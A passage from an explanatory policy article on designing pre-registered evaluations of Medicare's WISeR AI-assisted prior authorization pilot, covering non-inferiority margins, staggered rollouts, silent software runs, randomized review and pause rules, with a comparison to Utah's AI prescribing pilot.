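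Researchers also can't foresee everything when they write a plan. One written when CMS announced WISeR might not have allowed for the cut in payments for skin substitutes that began on the same day as the pilot. *Standard Operating Procedures* proposes that researchers also publish default rules for decisions their plan did not anticipate. For example, a rule could require evaluators to report results with and without any service whose price Medicare changes near the start date. Burlig would also let researchers depart from a plan if they still report everything they promised and label anything they add. In the Oregon Medicaid lottery study, the researchers marked each unplanned result with a caret (^).

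A strict plan could also discourage researchers from following up on surprises. *Promises and Perils of Pre-Analysis Plans* points out that money for follow-up studies is scarce, so an unplanned finding is often all the evidence anyone will get. This matters because a gatekeeper may harm patients in a way nobody expected. *In Praise of Moderation* suggests publishing a short report of the planned results and judging the full paper separately. Readers would then get the test CMS had promised as well as anything else its evaluators noticed.

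### What the plan has to settle

The plan should begin by stating which two situations the study compares. If it leaves this out, officials may later present a result about the approval requirement as a result about AI.

Naming the comparison states in advance stops evaluators from trying several sets and keeping the one with the most convenient result. There are about seven million ways to pick six states from the 44 outside WISeR, and some would make almost any pilot look harmless. The plan should also state how large a departure from parallel trends the conclusion must hold up under.

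The main outcomes should be harms that the gatekeeper is likely to cause, and for WISeR the most obvious is delay. Nobody outside the pilot states sends a request, so the nearest equivalent to a request date there is the date a doctor orders the treatment. CMS could pay a sample of clinics in every state to report those order dates, starting a year before the launch.

A longer wait isn't always harmful, since some patients are waiting for a treatment they don't need. Independent clinicians could read a random sample of the orders, without knowing the state or the company's decision, and mark those that meet Medicare's rules. The outcome would be the average wait among patients whose orders met the rules. Anyone still untreated after 90 days would count as having waited 90 days, so the average would include people who gave up. Patients whose doctors stopped ordering the treatment would have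 no order date, so the plan also needs a survey of pain and mobility among people with the relevant conditions.

Fixing the estimator and the level of clustering before a pilot begins prevents evaluators from choosing them based on the results. An evaluator who saw the results of several methods could, even in good faith, pick the most reassuring one.

Before launch, evaluators can also test their plan on old data, as Black and colleagues did for Medicaid. If evaluators added a serious simulated delay to the old data and the planned analysis detected it only a third of the time, CMS could still add states or collect better data.

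Analyzing subgroups can reveal losses among patients that an average would hide, but each added subgroup is another chance of a false alarm. The plan should name a few subgroups in advance and give reasons for choosing them. People who need repeated injections are an obvious choice, because Indiana's families lost most where they had to renew most often. This prevents critics from searching fifty groups for one that did badly by chance, and officials from dropping a group that did badly.

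### How much harm is too much

A non-inferiority margin is the largest worsening that would still be acceptable, and it is fixed in advance. Drug researchers use one to test whether a cheaper or safer drug works nearly as well as the existing one. The study passes only if the whole 95 percent confidence interval for the worsening lies below the margin.

Suppose the outcome is the share of members who visit an emergency room for back pain in a year, and officials set the margin at 0.10 percentage points. The pilot's estimated effect is a rise of 0.02 points, with an interval from −0.06 to 0.10. Because the interval includes zero, the difference is not significant in an ordinary test. But the top of the interval reaches the margin, so the study narrowly fails to rule out unacceptable harm.

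| Estimated rise, in points | 95 percent interval | Ordinary test | Test against a margin of 0.10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | −0.06 to 0.10 | No significant difference | Just fails |
| 0.02 | −0.02 to 0.06 | No significant difference | Passes |
| 0.02 | −0.30 to 0.34 | No significant difference | Fails badly |
| 0.05 | 0.02 to 0.08 | Significant harm | Passes |

The ordinary test gives the same result for all three studies with an estimate of 0.02, although one of them is nearly worthless. The study with an estimate of 0.05 found real harm, but less than the maximum officials had said they would accept.

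The margin also removes the advantage of a weak study. In the example, the standard error is about 0.04 points, and a harmless pilot would pass about 69 percent of the time. If the standard error were twice as large, it would pass only 23 percent of the time, so officials who wanted to expand the pilot would need a precise study.

A margin of 0.10 points sounds strict, but only about 3.2 percent of members use WISeR's services in a year. If they bore all the harm, dilution means that the rise among them could be

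0.10 ÷ 0.032 ≈ 3.1 points,

or one extra emergency visit for every 32 users. It is better to decide first how much worse off the affected patients may be. If officials would accept one extra visit per 100 users, the margin for the whole membership should be 0.032 points.

CMS has a reason to choose a loose margin, so patients and clinicians should help set it, and CMS should publish it before any results are in. For deaths, a study may have no realistic chance of meeting any margin that people would accept. In that case, CMS should acknowledge in the plan that the regional comparison can't test for an effect on deaths, and set up clinical reviews of individual cases instead.

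### Designs that need an early start

In a stepped-wedge trial, every region eventually gets the policy, and a lottery decides when. If 12 states join in three groups of four, there are 34,650 ways to assign them to start dates. Evaluators can compare the actual result with those the other assignments would have given if the policy had no effect, and so calculate how likely a result at least that large was to arise by chance.

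A staggered rollout has some serious weaknesses. Because more states have the policy as time passes, a general worsening can look like an effect of the policy unless the analysis adjusts carefully for time. Once the last group starts, no comparison states are left for detecting slow harms. If the groups start only a few months apart, officials will launch one before they know how the previous one fared. They also plan from the start to extend the policy everywhere, whatever the results. Keeping some randomly chosen regions out for the whole test, as Medicare did in its joint replacement model, avoids most of these problems.

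Officials can also begin with a silent period, in which the AI scores real requests but the people deciding them don't see the scores. A new WISeR state would have no requests yet, so the company could score the doctors' orders from the sample of clinics. Independent clinicians would judge the same cases, and CMS would learn how often the software was wrong, and whether the portal worked, before anyone lost treatment. A required pass mark at the end of a silent period would have delayed the launch in Ohio, where Innovaccer's software was incomplete.

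Running the software silently in the comparison states too would identify patients whom a company would probably have refused. A study of deaths could then follow only the people most at risk. Evaluators should use orders from before the announcement in both the pilot and comparison states, because doctors facing review will change what they order and how they describe it. A silent run can't show how much the software's advice sways clinicians or what a delay does to patients.

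The cleanest way to separate the software from the rest of WISeR is to assign requests at random to AI-assisted review or to clinicians working without AI, under the same rules and deadlines. If each method handled 10,000 requests and the clinicians alone refused 15 percent, the smallest difference in refusal rates that the study could reliably detect would be

2.8 × √(0.15 × 0.85 × 2/10,000) ≈ 0.014,

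or 1.4 percentage points. Two of WISeR's companies together refused more than 20,000 requests in three months, so a single state could supply enough cases, and the result would not depend on parallel trends.

The two methods would need separate reviewers, because clinicians who see the software's advice on some cases may start to judge other cases the same way. A request resubmitted after a refusal would have to be reviewed by the same method as before. Both groups of patients would face the approval requirement, so the experiment would not show any harm from the requirement itself, including harm to patients whose doctors never request approval. Companies would also need more clinicians, because software can now approve requests without a clinician.

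All of this requires good records, so for each request a company should store the software's version, its recommendation and reasons, the clinician's decision, and the time the clinician spent. CMS's examples of what companies must report include decision times, refusals and reversals, but not the software's recommendation.

Suppose the logs showed that clinicians agreed with 98 percent of the refusals the software suggested. The software could be excellent, or the clinicians could be signing without reading. To find out, the company could have clinicians decide a random sample of cases before seeing the recommendation. If their decisions matched only 80 percent of the suggested refusals in that sample, the software would be swaying them.

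### When to pause

CMS's request for applications gives no figure that would trigger a corrective plan, the loss of a company's pay or its removal from WISeR. A pilot's plan could state that if more than 5 percent of a week's decisions are late, the company must automatically approve every new request until it clears the backlog. That rule would probably have caught New Jersey's missing decision letters well before some were 23 days old. Automatic approval matters because pausing reviews while keeping the review requirement would make patients wait longer.

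CMS asked each applicant to estimate savings. It could also ask what share of requests each company expects to refuse, and publish the forecasts. A refusal rate twice the forecast would be a good reason to audit the company, even if the refusals turned out to be justified.

Rules that pause a pilot when health outcomes worsen need a stricter threshold for early checks. Evaluators who check emergency visits every month at the usual 5 percent significance threshold have much more than a 5 percent chance of raising a false alarm over a year. They should still count a paused state as a pilot state from its official start date, or its worst months could drop out of the estimate.

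In October 2026 Utah approved a pilot in which software from Nolla Health issues new prescriptions for acne. *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions* (Bruce, 2026) describes three stages of physician review, based on the number of patients. Physicians approve every prescription for the first 100 patients, review decisions after they are made up to the 500th patient, and then check a weekly sample. *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (ASCO AI in Oncology, 2026) reports that Utah added two other AI pilots, for refills and for pelvic floor therapy plans.

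Utah's *Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026) runs for 12 months from the day the company makes the system available. It relaxes some rules for the company and includes a safety protocol and a statement that Utah does not endorse the company's AI. Patients physically injured by the system can still take legal action under any law the agreement does not waive.

If physicians find no serious error among 100 patients, the true error rate could still be as high as about 3 percent. After 500 patients without one, the upper limit falls to about 0.6 percent. That limit may be reassuring for acne treatments, but less so for refusals of spinal surgery. A patient count is useful only with an error rate that would stop the move to the next stage, because a pilot could reach 100 patients with ten bad prescriptions among them.

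Utah's physicians can judge whether each decision was right, which can't be determined from a regional average. But a count of patients has no comparison group, so it can't show whether people do better or worse than they would have with a doctor. Utah's patients are also customers who choose the service, unlike patients in the WISeR states.

WISeR could still use the idea. An outside clinician could check each company's first 500 refusals before they took effect, then a random sample. But two of the companies each refused more than 500 requests a week on average in early 2026, so the number would have to be larger or apply to each service separately.

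### A sample plan for new WISeR states

If CMS adds states to WISeR, most of these commitments would fit on one page. The numbers below are illustrative.

| Item | Commitment |
|---|---|
| Contrast | The whole WISeR package against traditional Medicare without it |
| States | CMS lists 24 states that meet its criteria and publicly draws 12 by lot. Four start in January 2028, four in July 2028 and four in January 2029. The other 12 stay out until 2031. |
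| People | Members living in the 24 states the day before the announcement who had recent care for a condition that the services treat, wherever they later seek treatment |
| Main outcomes and largest acceptable harm | Wait from order to treatment, among orders that meet Medicare's rules: 3 days. Emergency visits for the same condition: 0.5 points. Share who report that pain stops them driving or climbing stairs: 3 points. |
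| Analysis | Compare each group only with states that have not started. Calculate error margins by state, and p-values by rerunning the lottery. |
| Power | Publish a simulation before the draw. If a harmless pilot would fail more than 20 percent of the time, add states. |
| Software | Silent run for three months in all 24 states. After each start, clinicians working without AI review a random fifth of requests. |
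| Subgroups | People who need repeated treatment, rural patients, and people who also have Medicaid |
| Pausing | Automatic approval if more than 5 percent of a week's decisions are late, or if auditors find more than 5 percent of a month's refusals wrong. No new group starts while any state is paused. |
| Reporting | All planned results by mid-2030, whatever they are, with unplanned results marked |

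The 3-day margin is realistic if each state's average wait drifts by about 2 days a year, as in the earlier example. Comparing 12 states with 12 others gives a standard error of

2 × √(1/12 + 1/12) ≈ 0.8 days,

and a harmless pilot would pass about 96 percent of the time. With only the first four states running, it would pass about 78 percent of the time. CMS would have to give up picking the states it most wants to include, although it could limit the 24 to states with high spending on the services.

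### What evaluators could still register for the first six

The pilot has already launched in the six current states, so it is too late there for a random draw or a pre-launch survey of pain. The injection counts for the first half of 2026 are public, and the records that Cohen and Cohen and Guariglia describe already show backlogs and refusals. A plan written now with these as its main outcomes would prove little.

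Neprash and Barnett's study did not estimate effects on illness or deaths, so Mathematica could still register a plan for analyzing surgery, painkiller prescriptions and emergency visits, along with a record of which data its staff have already examined. CMS could register a plan for independent clinicians to review a sample of refusals from 2026. In 2027, it could also begin randomly assigning requests to AI-assisted or ordinary review in any state where the company has enough clinicians.

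Evaluators should also plan for the pilot's possible end. If Congress cuts off its funding, the six states will return to the old system on a known date. If the approval requirement caused the drop in injections, injection use in those states should then recover relative to other states. If it doesn't, something else may have caused the drop, or doctors may have permanently changed their habits. Evaluators can register now which outcomes they expect to recover, by how much and how soon. They should exclude the weeks just before the end from the comparison, because clinics may postpone treatments then to avoid the approval step.
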